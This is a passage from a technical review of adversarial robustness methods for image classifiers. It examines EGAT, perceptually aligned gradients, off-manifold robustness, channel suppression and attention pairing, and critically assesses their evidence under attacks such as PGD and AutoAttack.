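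In the same paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested how adversarial training affects the maps by training networks with TRADES and raising the weight of its adversarial term from 0 to 10. Robust accuracy rose from 0.00% to 34.87%, and the distance left after the map attack nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6. But the starting distance grew almost as fast, from 10.4 to 18.6, so the attack still closed 38% of the gap on the most robust network, compared with 40% on the undefended one.

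Whether adversarial training stabilises attribution maps therefore depends on the measure and the data. In tests by Singh and colleagues, it raised the overlap of the top pixels from 40.25% to 69.00% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 60.43% to 39.67% on SVHN. Sparseness could partly explain the drop, since Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrates attributions on fewer pixels. If only 60 pixels matter in a map, the other 40 of its top 100 have attributions close to zero, and a tiny change can replace them with other pixels. The overlap then falls even though the important part of the map stays the same.

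### EGAT and its missing baseline

Explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), the 2026 method of Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports much larger gains than any of these methods. It combines stable maps with guidance about where the map should point. Written out, the three terms that it adds to the ordinary classification loss are

L_adv = KL( f(x) ‖ f(x_adv) ) + 0.2 · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_adv)‖₂

L_egl = BCE( Φ(x), M(x) )

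L_reg = CE( f(x̃), y ) + ‖Φ̃ − Φ(x̃)‖₁ + ‖Φ(x)‖₁

KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, so the first half of L_adv is the adversarial term of TRADES. Φ is the Grad-CAM map, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) compares it with a guide map M. In L_reg, x̃ is a blend of two training images of the same class, Φ̃ is the same blend of their maps, and CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. L_adv, L_egl and L_reg have weights 0.5, 1 and 1.

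EGAT avoids the need for annotation by using the greyscale version of the image as M, on the grounds that it captures contrast and the outlines of objects. But greyscale values are highest where the image is bright, so for a black dog on snow, the guide map highlights the snow. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* makes the same objection to the method of Singh and colleagues, which fails when the object is darker than its surroundings.

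Chen, Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for stable maps. If two images differ only in their background, the change in the prediction is at most the first-order bound (the background gradient times the distance between the images) plus a curvature term. The proof treats the map Φ as the input gradient, but the experiments stabilise Grad-CAM maps instead, so the argument doesn't cover the method as trained.

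They trained ResNet-50 networks on two benchmarks. VLCS contains photographs in five categories from four sources, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from camera traps at four locations. The main attack was 10-step PGD with ε = 0.02, or about 5/255. On Caltech101, one of the VLCS sources, EGAT kept 98.23% accuracy, compared with 77.43% for the best rival. On LabelMe, another source, EGAT kept 55.66%, compared with 7.31% for the best rival.

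The comparison methods include a gradient penalty, IG-NORM and several methods designed for changes in the data, but no network with plain PGD training. One of them, DMADA, uses a form of adversarial training adapted to changes between data sources. Its accuracy under attack on LabelMe was 0.93%, lower than the undefended network's 4.24%, so it can't replace the missing PGD baseline.

The ablation study shows where the gains come from. The table gives accuracy under PGD for the seven datasets other than Caltech101.

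| Dataset | Ordinary training | EGAT without L_adv | EGAT without L_egl | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 11.32% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 7.42% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 17.22% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 36.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.89% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 4.35% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
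| Location 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Removing L_adv eliminates nearly all the robustness on most datasets, but removing the greyscale guidance does not. Without the guidance, robust accuracy is about the same or higher on six of the eight datasets, counting Caltech101's drop from 98.23% to 97.34% as about the same. The average over all eight rises from 56.5% to 58.1%. The guidance does change the explanations. On Location 46, hiding the region that the map highlights lowers the predicted probability of the correct class by 58 points with guidance and 38 points without it.

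Better guide maps might help more. When Chen, Chen and colleagues used regions marked by people as the guide map instead of the greyscale image, clean accuracy on unfamiliar data sources improved, for example from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09. They don't report robust accuracy for that comparison.

The ablation also doesn't show whether stable maps help. The version without L_egl, which the paper calls "AT-only", still penalises changes between the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images, and L_reg still contains two map terms. A run with all the map terms set to zero would be close to TRADES with blended images. Without that run, we can't rule out that the whole advantage over the undefended network comes from ordinary adversarial training.

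The attack may be weak as well. The undefended network kept 38.51% accuracy on Caltech101 under PGD, whereas in tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the same kind of attack left an undefended ResNet-50 with almost no accuracy on ImageNet. The Caltech101 task is easier, with five classes, which could explain part of the difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues also used FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, and SCA, which alters images with a diffusion model. They did not test whether the 98.23% holds under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

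## Does a gradient that resembles the image make a model robust?

Networks trained to have image-like input gradients are usually more robust than ordinarily trained networks, but in most tests they are less robust than adversarially trained ones. The resemblance itself may not be the cause, because removing noise from a gradient also tends to make it smaller, and a smaller gradient by itself makes a network harder to attack.

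### What the gradients of robust networks look like

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks make sense to a person, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Researchers call gradients that make sense to a person perceptually aligned. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) check whether a network has such gradients by running a targeted attack with a very large ε. If it does, the attacked image takes on visible features of the target class.

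A model can have gradients that resemble the image without being trained on adversarial examples. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found such gradients under randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image.

How closely a gradient resembles the object is hard to measure, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely it follows the image's edges. For each pixel, they compared the largest absolute derivative of the target class's logit with the strength of the edge there, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was about −0.45 for an ordinarily trained Swin-B and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. This means the ordinary network is most sensitive in flat regions such as sky, while the robust one is most sensitive at outlines. The Swin-B trained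 with a gradient penalty also had a correlation of +0.56, although its penalty depends only on the gradient's size.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance through the distance to the decision boundary. Write g for the gradient of the margin, ρ for the first-order distance to the boundary and α for the alignment between gradient and image:

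ρ(x) = margin/‖g‖₂,   α(x) = |x·g|/‖g‖₂

In a linear classifier with no constant term, the margin is g·x, where g is the gradient and x is the image. A correctly classified image's distance from the decision boundary therefore equals its alignment with the gradient, g·x/‖g‖. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), and so has length 1. If the classifier's weights are also (0.6, 0.8), the boundary is at distance 1. A classifier with weights (0.8, −0.5) also classifies x correctly, but its boundary is only 0.085 away.

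The same example shows why the gradient's direction and size are hard to separate. In this model, the gradient at a given margin is smaller exactly when it is better aligned with x. To give x a margin of 1, the first classifier needs a weight vector of length 1, and the second needs one nearly twelve times as long.

For other networks there is only an inequality, which Chan and colleagues quote as

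ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + C/‖g‖₂

with C a positive constant. This puts a ceiling on robustness. A network whose gradient is long and badly aligned can't be very robust, but a well-aligned network can still fall far below the ceiling. The last term also grows as the gradient shrinks, so a network with a small enough gradient may be robust without any alignment. The bound therefore gives some reason to expect alignment in robust networks and very little reason to expect robustness in aligned ones. Etmann and colleagues also found that the connection is stronger the more linear the network is.

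### Fooling a discriminator

The first attempt to run the implication backwards was the Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network (JARN), the method of Chan and colleagues that sets a second network to tell gradients from real images. Its loss is

L + λ · [ log D(x) + log(1 − D(a(∇ₓL))) ]

where D is the second network's estimate of the probability that its input is a training image. The small layer a converts the gradient to the range of pixel values. D learns to raise the term in brackets, while the classifier and the layer a learn to lower it. The program also adds random noise of up to ε to each training image. Chan and colleagues applied the term only in the last quarter of training, which worked about as well as using it throughout.

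They tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 7.48% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7% | 0.05% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| FGSM adversarial | 91.7% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| JARN and FGSM adversarial | 84.8% | 60.1% | 46.7% |
| PGD adversarial | 87.3% | 55.5% | 45.9% |

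Noise alone accounts for nearly half of JARN's 15.5% accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack later reduced that accuracy to 0.26%. Chan and colleagues had argued that JARN wasn't masking gradients, because adversarial examples from other networks did less damage than direct attacks. That check didn't reveal how many adversarial examples PGD failed to find. The comparison with the gradient penalty isn't informative either, because the penalised network has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to matter.

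On MNIST, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, while Boopathy and colleagues measured 89.0% for adversarial training at the same ε. Given the CIFAR-10 result, JARN's higher accuracy is more likely due to a failed attack than to a better defence.

Combining JARN with FGSM training looks stronger. It is 0.8 points ahead of PGD training and took 294 seconds per epoch instead of 704. But when the PGD attack was lengthened from 10 to 20 steps, its accuracy fell by 5.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the PGD-trained network, so a longer attack could put PGD training ahead. FGSM training alone had led to catastrophic overfitting, with 94.5% accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. The JARN term may have helped mainly by preventing this, as some curvature penalties do.

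### Copying the gradient of a robust teacher

A gradient can also come from a network that is already robust. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, call their method input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). It works in three steps:

1. Take a teacher that someone has adversarially trained on one dataset, such as MNIST.
2. Replace its last layer, train that layer briefly on clean images from the new task, and freeze the whole teacher.
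3. Train a student on clean images of the new task, with a loss that pulls its input gradient towards the teacher's.

With g_s for the student's gradient and g_t for the teacher's, the student's loss is

L + λ₁ · [ log D(g_t) + log(1 − D(g_s)) ] + λ₂ · ‖g_s − g_t‖₂²

The teacher and student can have different architectures, which copying weights would not allow. If they take images of different sizes, the program crops, pads or resizes the images before passing them to the teacher.

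On CIFAR-10, a student with an MNIST teacher had 93.6% clean accuracy and 43.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The adversarially trained network was close under the same attack, at 45.9%, but had 6 points less clean accuracy. However, the student's accuracy was still falling fast as the attack took more steps, from 56.9% at 10 steps to 43.5% at 20. Another student, whose images passed through a trained upscaling filter, dropped from 32.4% at 20 steps to 18.7% at 100. The most convincing result is for a student with a Tiny-ImageNet teacher and ordinary resizing, which kept 43.0% at 100 steps, against 45.3% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 88.7%, against 87.25%. Chan and colleagues don't report gradient-free attacks on any of these students.

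It is not obvious what the student with the MNIST teacher could learn about CIFAR-10 from that teacher's gradients, beyond a general pattern. When the last layer of the same MNIST network was fine-tuned for longer, the network itself classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0.12% under attack.

IGAM can't show whether gradient direction matters by itself, because both of its loss terms can also transfer the small size of a robust network's gradient. The squared difference is zero only if the two gradients match in length as well as direction, and the discriminator D receives the gradients without any layer that could hide their scale. Both terms helped in an ablation with a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, where robust accuracy was 3.9% without the discriminator term, 16.0% without the squared difference and 21.7% with both.

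### Pointing the gradient at the class

Ganz and colleagues removed size from the loss. They compare directions only, through the cosine of the angle between each class's gradient and a target tₖ:

L + λ · Σₖ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓfₖ, tₖ) ]

Doubling a gradient leaves its cosine unchanged. The training images are clean, and no robust teacher is involved.

The simplest targets point from the image x to a representative rₖ of class k, so tₖ = rₖ − x. The representative can be one arbitrary training image of the class, the mean of all of them, or the one closest to x. A more elaborate target comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps and so estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. By Bayes' rule,

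∇ₓ log p(k|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|k) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The program subtracts the model's estimate for images in general from its estimate for images of class k. The difference should point towards whatever makes an image more typical of that class. The program takes both estimates at a medium noise level because they are almost identical at low noise and have little to do with the particular image at high noise.

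These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
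| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Unlike JARN, this method trains models that remain robust under AutoAttack. Adversarial training for the matching attack still gives better robustness and higher clean accuracy, except when data are scarce. On STL, which has 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% under L-infinity attack at ε = 4/255, while adversarial training gave 54.90% and 28.30%. Class means also beat adversarial training on STL. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer trained from scratch with diffusion targets did much better on clean images and L2 attacks than one trained adversarially, but slightly worse on L-infinity attacks (22.1% against 24.62%).

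Surprisingly, a single arbitrary image per class works better than the nearest one, though it hardly captures how people see a class. Some of the gain may come from smoothness rather than from anything perceptual. The vector rₖ − x is the gradient of −½‖x − rₖ‖², a very smooth function, and the difference between two such functions is linear in x. A network with these functions as logits would therefore have no curvature in its margins. The nearest image, by contrast, can change abruptly as x changes. Replacing rₖ with a random pattern for each class would test this explanation.

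Ganz and colleagues also added their term to adversarial training. Combined with L2 adversarial training, it raised accuracy under L2 attack only from 60.82% to 61.73% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points. Combined with TRADES on a WideResNet, it did better:

| Training | Clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| TRADES with aligned gradients | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |

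All three figures rise, so the gain doesn't come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. This is better evidence that an added signal helps than the 0.37 points that a gradient penalty contributed on ImageNet. But the baseline is modest. The single-step method that adjusts the attack norm reached 42.43% with a WideResNet, so the added signal might improve a better-tuned version of TRADES by less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also note that the method brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet.

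### Training the gradient to follow edges

A simpler target needs neither a generative model nor class representatives. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on ImageNet with the extra term

1 − cos( ∇ₓfₖ, e(x) ),   e(x) = |u ∗ x|² + |v ∗ x|²

Here u and v are filters that respond to horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and ∗ is convolution, so e(x) is large at edges. The program draws the class k at random for each image, with a higher chance of drawing classes to which the network assigns a higher probability. The term does not penalise the gradient's size.

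| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Correlation of saliency with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 |

An increase in robust accuracy from zero to 35.02% is remarkable for a network trained without attacked images or a penalty on the size of its gradient. The network reaches 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider this significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

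Two failed variants complicate that reading. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of the logit made no progress in 27 epochs of training. Aligning the saliency map, which discards the sign of each derivative, trained successfully and produced maps that looked like the images, but the network was not robust. It met the training objective with a gradient whose sign flips from pixel to pixel while its absolute value follows the edges. Visible resemblance in the saliency map is therefore not enough for robustness. In the successful version, the target e(x) is never negative, so neighbouring pixels along an edge have to affect the logit in the same direction, which makes the gradient smoother as well as more image-like.

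The table is also evidence against resemblance as the main cause. Of the three robust networks, the edge-trained one has the highest correlation with edges but the lowest accuracy under attack.

The edge term can't guarantee robustness, because it gives every class the same target. A network could satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit, as long as that function's gradient follows the edges of each training image. The function would cancel in the softmax, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's construction, and leave every decision unchanged. The trained network clearly did more than this, but the cancellation may explain why its loss gradient follows edges less closely (+0.39) than those of the other two robust networks (+0.57).

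### Direction or size?

A cosine loss doesn't depend on the gradient's length, but training with it can still change that length. Suppose a class gradient g consists of a useful part of length a along the target and noise at right angles to it. Its cosine with the target is a/‖g‖₂, so its length is 10a at a cosine of 0.1 and 2a at a cosine of 0.5. If training raises the cosine from 0.1 to 0.5 by removing noise and leaves the useful part unchanged, the gradient becomes five times shorter. Training could also raise the cosine by lengthening the useful part and keeping the noise, so a shorter gradient is likely but not certain.

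Measuring the gradients would show which of these happened. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report gradient norms for the other networks but not for the edge-trained one. The evidence for JARN is indirect. Its loss rose much less steeply around the image than an ordinary network's, and Chan and colleagues suggest that forcing gradients to look like images leaves fewer of them available. Ganz and colleagues found that a larger λ gave both better alignment and more robustness. This dose-response pattern could mean that alignment produces robustness, but a larger λ could equally well remove more noise and shorten the gradient further.

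The gradient penalty reverses these experiments. It targets only the gradient's size, yet it makes the gradient follow edges as closely as adversarial training does. If training for either property also produces the other, a common cause is at least as plausible as one property causing the other.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose such a cause in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The gradient at each image then splits into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. Changes along the surface turn one plausible image into another, while changes off it produce something like static.

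They call a network off-manifold robust if random noise off the surface changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. For very small noise u, the change in output is g·u, and its average square is proportional to the squared length of the relevant part of the gradient. The ratio of the two effects is therefore

‖g_off‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

This is also their measure of how far the gradient departs from the manifold, so off-manifold robustness and on-manifold alignment are equivalent in the limit of small noise.

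A penalty on the whole gradient should push a network this way, because

λ‖g‖₂² = λ‖g_on‖₂² + λ‖g_off‖₂²

Shrinking g_on raises the task loss, because the network needs g_on to tell classes apart, but shrinking g_off need not raise it. Shrinking g_off also makes the gradient both more image-like and shorter. For example, if g_on has length 0.3 and g_off has length 0.4, reducing g_off to 0.1 lowers the off-manifold share of the squared gradient from 64% to 10%, and the gradient's total length from 0.5 to 0.32.

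Alignment with the manifold of all natural images doesn't quite match what people see, since changing the background can also produce a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from a distractor that is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true class probabilities, lie on the signal manifold.

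To test the account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty and other robustness methods at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, estimated the directions along the manifold. The outcome fell into three stages:

- With little regularisation, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it.
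- With more, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it hardly changed. The gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model.
- With too much, sensitivity along the manifold fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less image-like again.

In the last stage, the networks became even less sensitive to noise while their alignment got worse, so alignment doesn't simply increase with insensitivity.

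This theory is better at explaining why robust training produces image-like gradients than why such gradients would make a model robust. The ratio doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so a network whose gradient lies entirely on the manifold can still have a very large gradient, which an attacker can exploit. The theorem also covers random noise rather than the worst-case perturbation. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

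Even robust networks may match natural images only loosely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of a network's "perceptual manifold". Alignment was at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones. This comparison concerns whole sets of images, not the gradient at one image, so it doesn't contradict the edge correlations. But it makes it harder to argue that today's robust networks are robust because they closely fit natural images.

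Other current work assumes the link runs both ways. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites Ganz and colleagues for the claim that alignment can increase robustness, and uses the link to explain a loss of privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a network to reconstruct its training images. The gradients that guide the reconstruction generally had more recognisable structure in networks with greater adversarial robustness.

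Neither of these 2026 papers separates the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. An experiment could train networks with the same average ratio of margin to gradient norm but different alignment, then compare them under AutoAttack. If the better-aligned networks were no more robust, the resemblance would be a by-product. An easier test would repeat the edge training with the edges of a different image as the target, so that the gradient would still be smooth but would no longer resemble the input image.

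## Can internal features and attention maps guide the training of image models?

Internal features and attention maps can guide the training of image models, but most of the gains over adversarial training are small. Channel suppression, the most closely examined method, improved robust accuracy by up to 16 points under one attack and by about 1 to 3 points under AutoAttack, but a later adaptive attack removed the gain. A 2026 method that corrects for misleading backgrounds reportedly gained 1 to 2 points over the closest competing method under AutoAttack.

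### How a small change grows inside the network

The methods in the previous section shape the gradient at the pixels. An attack also has to pass through every layer of the network on its way to the output, and a defender can try to stop it there. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, write the change that a perturbation δ causes in the features h of layer ℓ as

Δhₗ ≈ Jₗδ,   ‖Δhₗ‖ ≤ ( ‖D₁W₁‖ · ‖D₂W₂‖ · … · ‖DₗWₗ‖ ) · ‖δ‖

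Jₗ is the derivative of the layer's features with respect to the pixels, Wₖ holds the weights of layer k, and Dₖ holds the slopes of its activation function. Each factor is the most that one layer can stretch a small change. If eight layers can each stretch it to 1.5 times its length, the change may end up almost 26 times as long. This is an upper bound, since one layer may shrink a perturbation that the previous layer stretched.

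An attack's effect is visible in a convolutional network's channels, each of which responds to one learned pattern. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, averaged each channel of a late layer over all positions in the image and compared clean CIFAR-10 images with their PGD-attacked versions. In ordinarily trained networks, the attack raised the activations overall and spread them more evenly across channels. It frequently activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training brought the activations back down, but attacked images still activated many of these channels.

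These channels matter because the last layer of such a network is linear. The score of a class is the sum of the channel averages, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose an attack raises 150 channels by 0.5 each, and each has a weight of −0.02 for "panda". Each channel lowers the panda score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 1.5.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used these weights to check which channels were responsible. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, attacked images still over-activated about 150 channels that counted against the correct class. The network's robustness also varied widely by class, with 69.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD on cars and 16.7% on cats. For cars, but not for cats, the most active channels were also the ones with the largest weights.

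### Channel-wise activation suppression

Bai and colleagues' method, CAS, inserts a small module after a late layer. The module works as follows:

1. It averages each channel k over all positions, which gives one number aₖ per channel.
2. An auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer with weights M, predicts the class from these averages. The weight Mₖ꜀ expresses how much channel k counts towards class c.
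3. The module multiplies channel k by its weight for one class. During training this is the true class y, and at test time it is the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts.
4. The rest of the network continues from the reweighted channels.

The program trains the network and the S inserted modules together on adversarial images, with the loss

CE( p(x_adv), y ) + (β/S) · Σₛ CE( p̂ₛ(x_adv), y )

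CE is the cross-entropy loss, p is the network's final prediction, and p̂ₛ is the prediction of module s. The weight β controls how much the modules' own accuracy counts.

CAS therefore changes the deployed network as well as its training. In an ablation, Bai and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier but left out the multiplication. Accuracy under PGD was then 44.20%, compared with 46.50% for ordinary adversarial training and 48.88% for the full method. The module also has to be placed late in the network. Placing it after the second of four blocks lowered accuracy to 40.26%, probably because early features contain too little information about the class.

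Bai and colleagues added CAS to three forms of adversarial training, including TRADES and MART (which gives more weight to misclassified images). These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, with ε = 8/255. C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between logits.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% |
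| Adversarial with CAS | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% |
| TRADES with CAS | 85.83% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% |
| MART | 82.16% | 52.67% | 49.44% | 45.45% |
| MART with CAS | 86.95% | 54.37% | 63.16% | 46.39% |

The 16-point gain for TRADES under C&W shrinks to 0.9 points under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues attribute the C&W result to the larger margins that CAS produces, but AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that C&W missed for many of the images. NAttack, a gradient-free attack, must have missed even more, because it left adversarially trained CAS networks with 83.32% accuracy, barely below their clean accuracy.

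At each network's best checkpoint, the AutoAttack gains from CAS were even smaller for adversarial training (0.8 points) and TRADES (0.1 points), but slightly larger for MART (1.4 points). On this evidence, CAS improves clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points and robust accuracy by very little.

### Attacking the module

The choice of class in step 3 hinders gradient-based attacks. The module selects one column of M, and this selection has no useful derivative, so the gradient of the final prediction doesn't reflect that fooling the auxiliary classifier would replace all the channel weights at once. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked the joint loss, which includes the auxiliary predictions, but they gave the modules' loss the same weight in the attack as in training.

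Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose that weight. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 with CAS had 86.73% clean accuracy. Under 100-step PGD it scored:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.24% |
| Final prediction and modules, β = 2 | 50.62% |
| Both modules, ignoring the final prediction | 46.55% |
| First module only | 43.22% |

The accuracy in the first row is higher than the clean accuracy, so that attack corrected more mistakes than it caused. The accuracy in the last row is lower than the 44.72% that the same network reaches without CAS. An attacker who knows about the module can target it, which turns the apparent gain into a loss of 1.5 points.

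Yan and colleagues tested 2,000 images against a reduced AutoAttack of two attacks and measured 42.70% accuracy with CAS and 44.00% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference could be chance. Even so, the result conflicts with the 2.8-point gain that Bai and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues used two modules, whereas Bai and colleagues got their best PGD result with one. Bai and colleagues also attacked the module alone and found its predictions slightly more robust than those of plain adversarial training (47.99% against 46.50%).

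### What the successors changed

Yan and colleagues object that CAS never checks whether the channels it suppresses are the harmful ones. Nothing in its formula keeps the weights positive either, so a channel with a negative weight changes sign instead of switching off. Their own method, CIFS, measures influence directly. A small probe network makes a provisional prediction from a layer's features, and the program differentiates the sum of its two highest logits with respect to each channel. It turns the resulting relevance gₖ into a multiplier that can't be negative, for example

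mₖ = exp(gₖ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

Channels that count against both classes receive multipliers near zero. Using two logits protects against mistakes by the probe. Under 20-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images but among the first two for 71.71%. If the mask depended only on the top class, an attacker who fooled the probe would also fool the network. In Yan and colleagues' tests of such a mask, the probe and the network had identical accuracy.

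These are the results on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, with the worst value of β for each defence:

| Training | Clean, last epoch | Robust, last epoch | Robust, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.56% | 44.72% | 49.47% |
| With CAS | 86.73% | 43.22% | 45.69% |
| With CIFS | 83.86% | 48.70% | 49.76% |

At the last epoch, CIFS leads plain adversarial training by 4 points under PGD and 2.2 points under the reduced AutoAttack. At the best epoch, its lead under PGD is only 0.3 points. Adversarially trained networks often overfit, so their robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls with further training. CIFS mostly prevented this fall. Stopping plain training early works nearly as well for a ResNet-18, without any new module, and works better for a WideResNet, with 54.17% for plain training and 52.03% for CIFS. Combining CIFS with TRADES lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD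 from 48.83% to 43.65%, so the benefit also depends on the training method.

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) scales each activation separately instead of working on whole channels, and reports gains of up to 20.51 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack's logit-ratio attack and Square Attack, however, its ResNet-18 scored 2.19 points below CAS, the earlier channel-based method, despite its finer control over activations.

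### Pairing clean and attacked images

Another family leaves the architecture alone and asks the network to process a clean image and its attacked version in the same way. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied this to the class scores. With z for the logits and d for a measure of distance, they added to adversarial training the term

λ · d( z(x), z(x_adv) )

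Adversarial logit pairing was reported to raise accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye then attacked the defence within its own threat model and reduced accuracy to 0.6% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018).

The weakness of this term is that it depends on how training generates x_adv. It is small whenever the logits match on those attacked images, and a network can achieve this through gradient masking as well as real robustness.

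Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, paired attention maps as well as logits. "Attention" here means a summary of a convolutional layer, with no attention head involved. A common version squares the activations at each position and adds them up over the channels:

Q(i, j) = Σₖ fₖ(i, j)²

The additional term penalises the distance between Q for the clean image and Q for the attacked one. On a set of flower photographs in 17 categories, Goodman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy under a grey-box PGD attack of 200 steps and 51% under a black-box one, compared with 34% and 39% for earlier methods. Neither attacker had full access to the defended network, so these figures don't show how the network would perform against the kind of attack that broke logit pairing.

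The map Q also doesn't reveal the problem that channel suppression addresses. Suppose an attack changes the activations at one position from 3 in a "panda" channel and 4 in a "gibbon" channel to 4 and 3. Q is 25 in both cases, although the evidence at that position now favours the other animal. Matching maps therefore guides where the network attends, but not which features it detects there.

*AGKD-BML* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) combines map matching with a constraint on the features. The student learns to match its attention map on an attacked image to one from a teacher network, which is trained on clean images and then frozen. The target map therefore stays fixed, whereas in ordinary pairing both maps change as the network learns. A second loss uses two attacks. One pushes an image towards the class that the student most confuses it with, and the other pushes an image of that class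 towards the first image's class. The loss pulls the features of an image and its attacked version together, and pushes the features of the two attacked images apart.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Vision transformers have real attention heads, which read from patches of the image. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) randomly block the gradients that flow through some of the attention blocks during adversarial training, or remove the perturbation from some of the patches. Both changes made the trained transformers more robust, and neither involves measuring attention.

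Random blocking is a useful control for anyone who wants to train attention weights. It uses no information about which tokens matter, so a method that does should outperform it. Otherwise, the method's gain may come from disturbing the training attack, which keeps the network from adapting to one narrow kind of perturbation.

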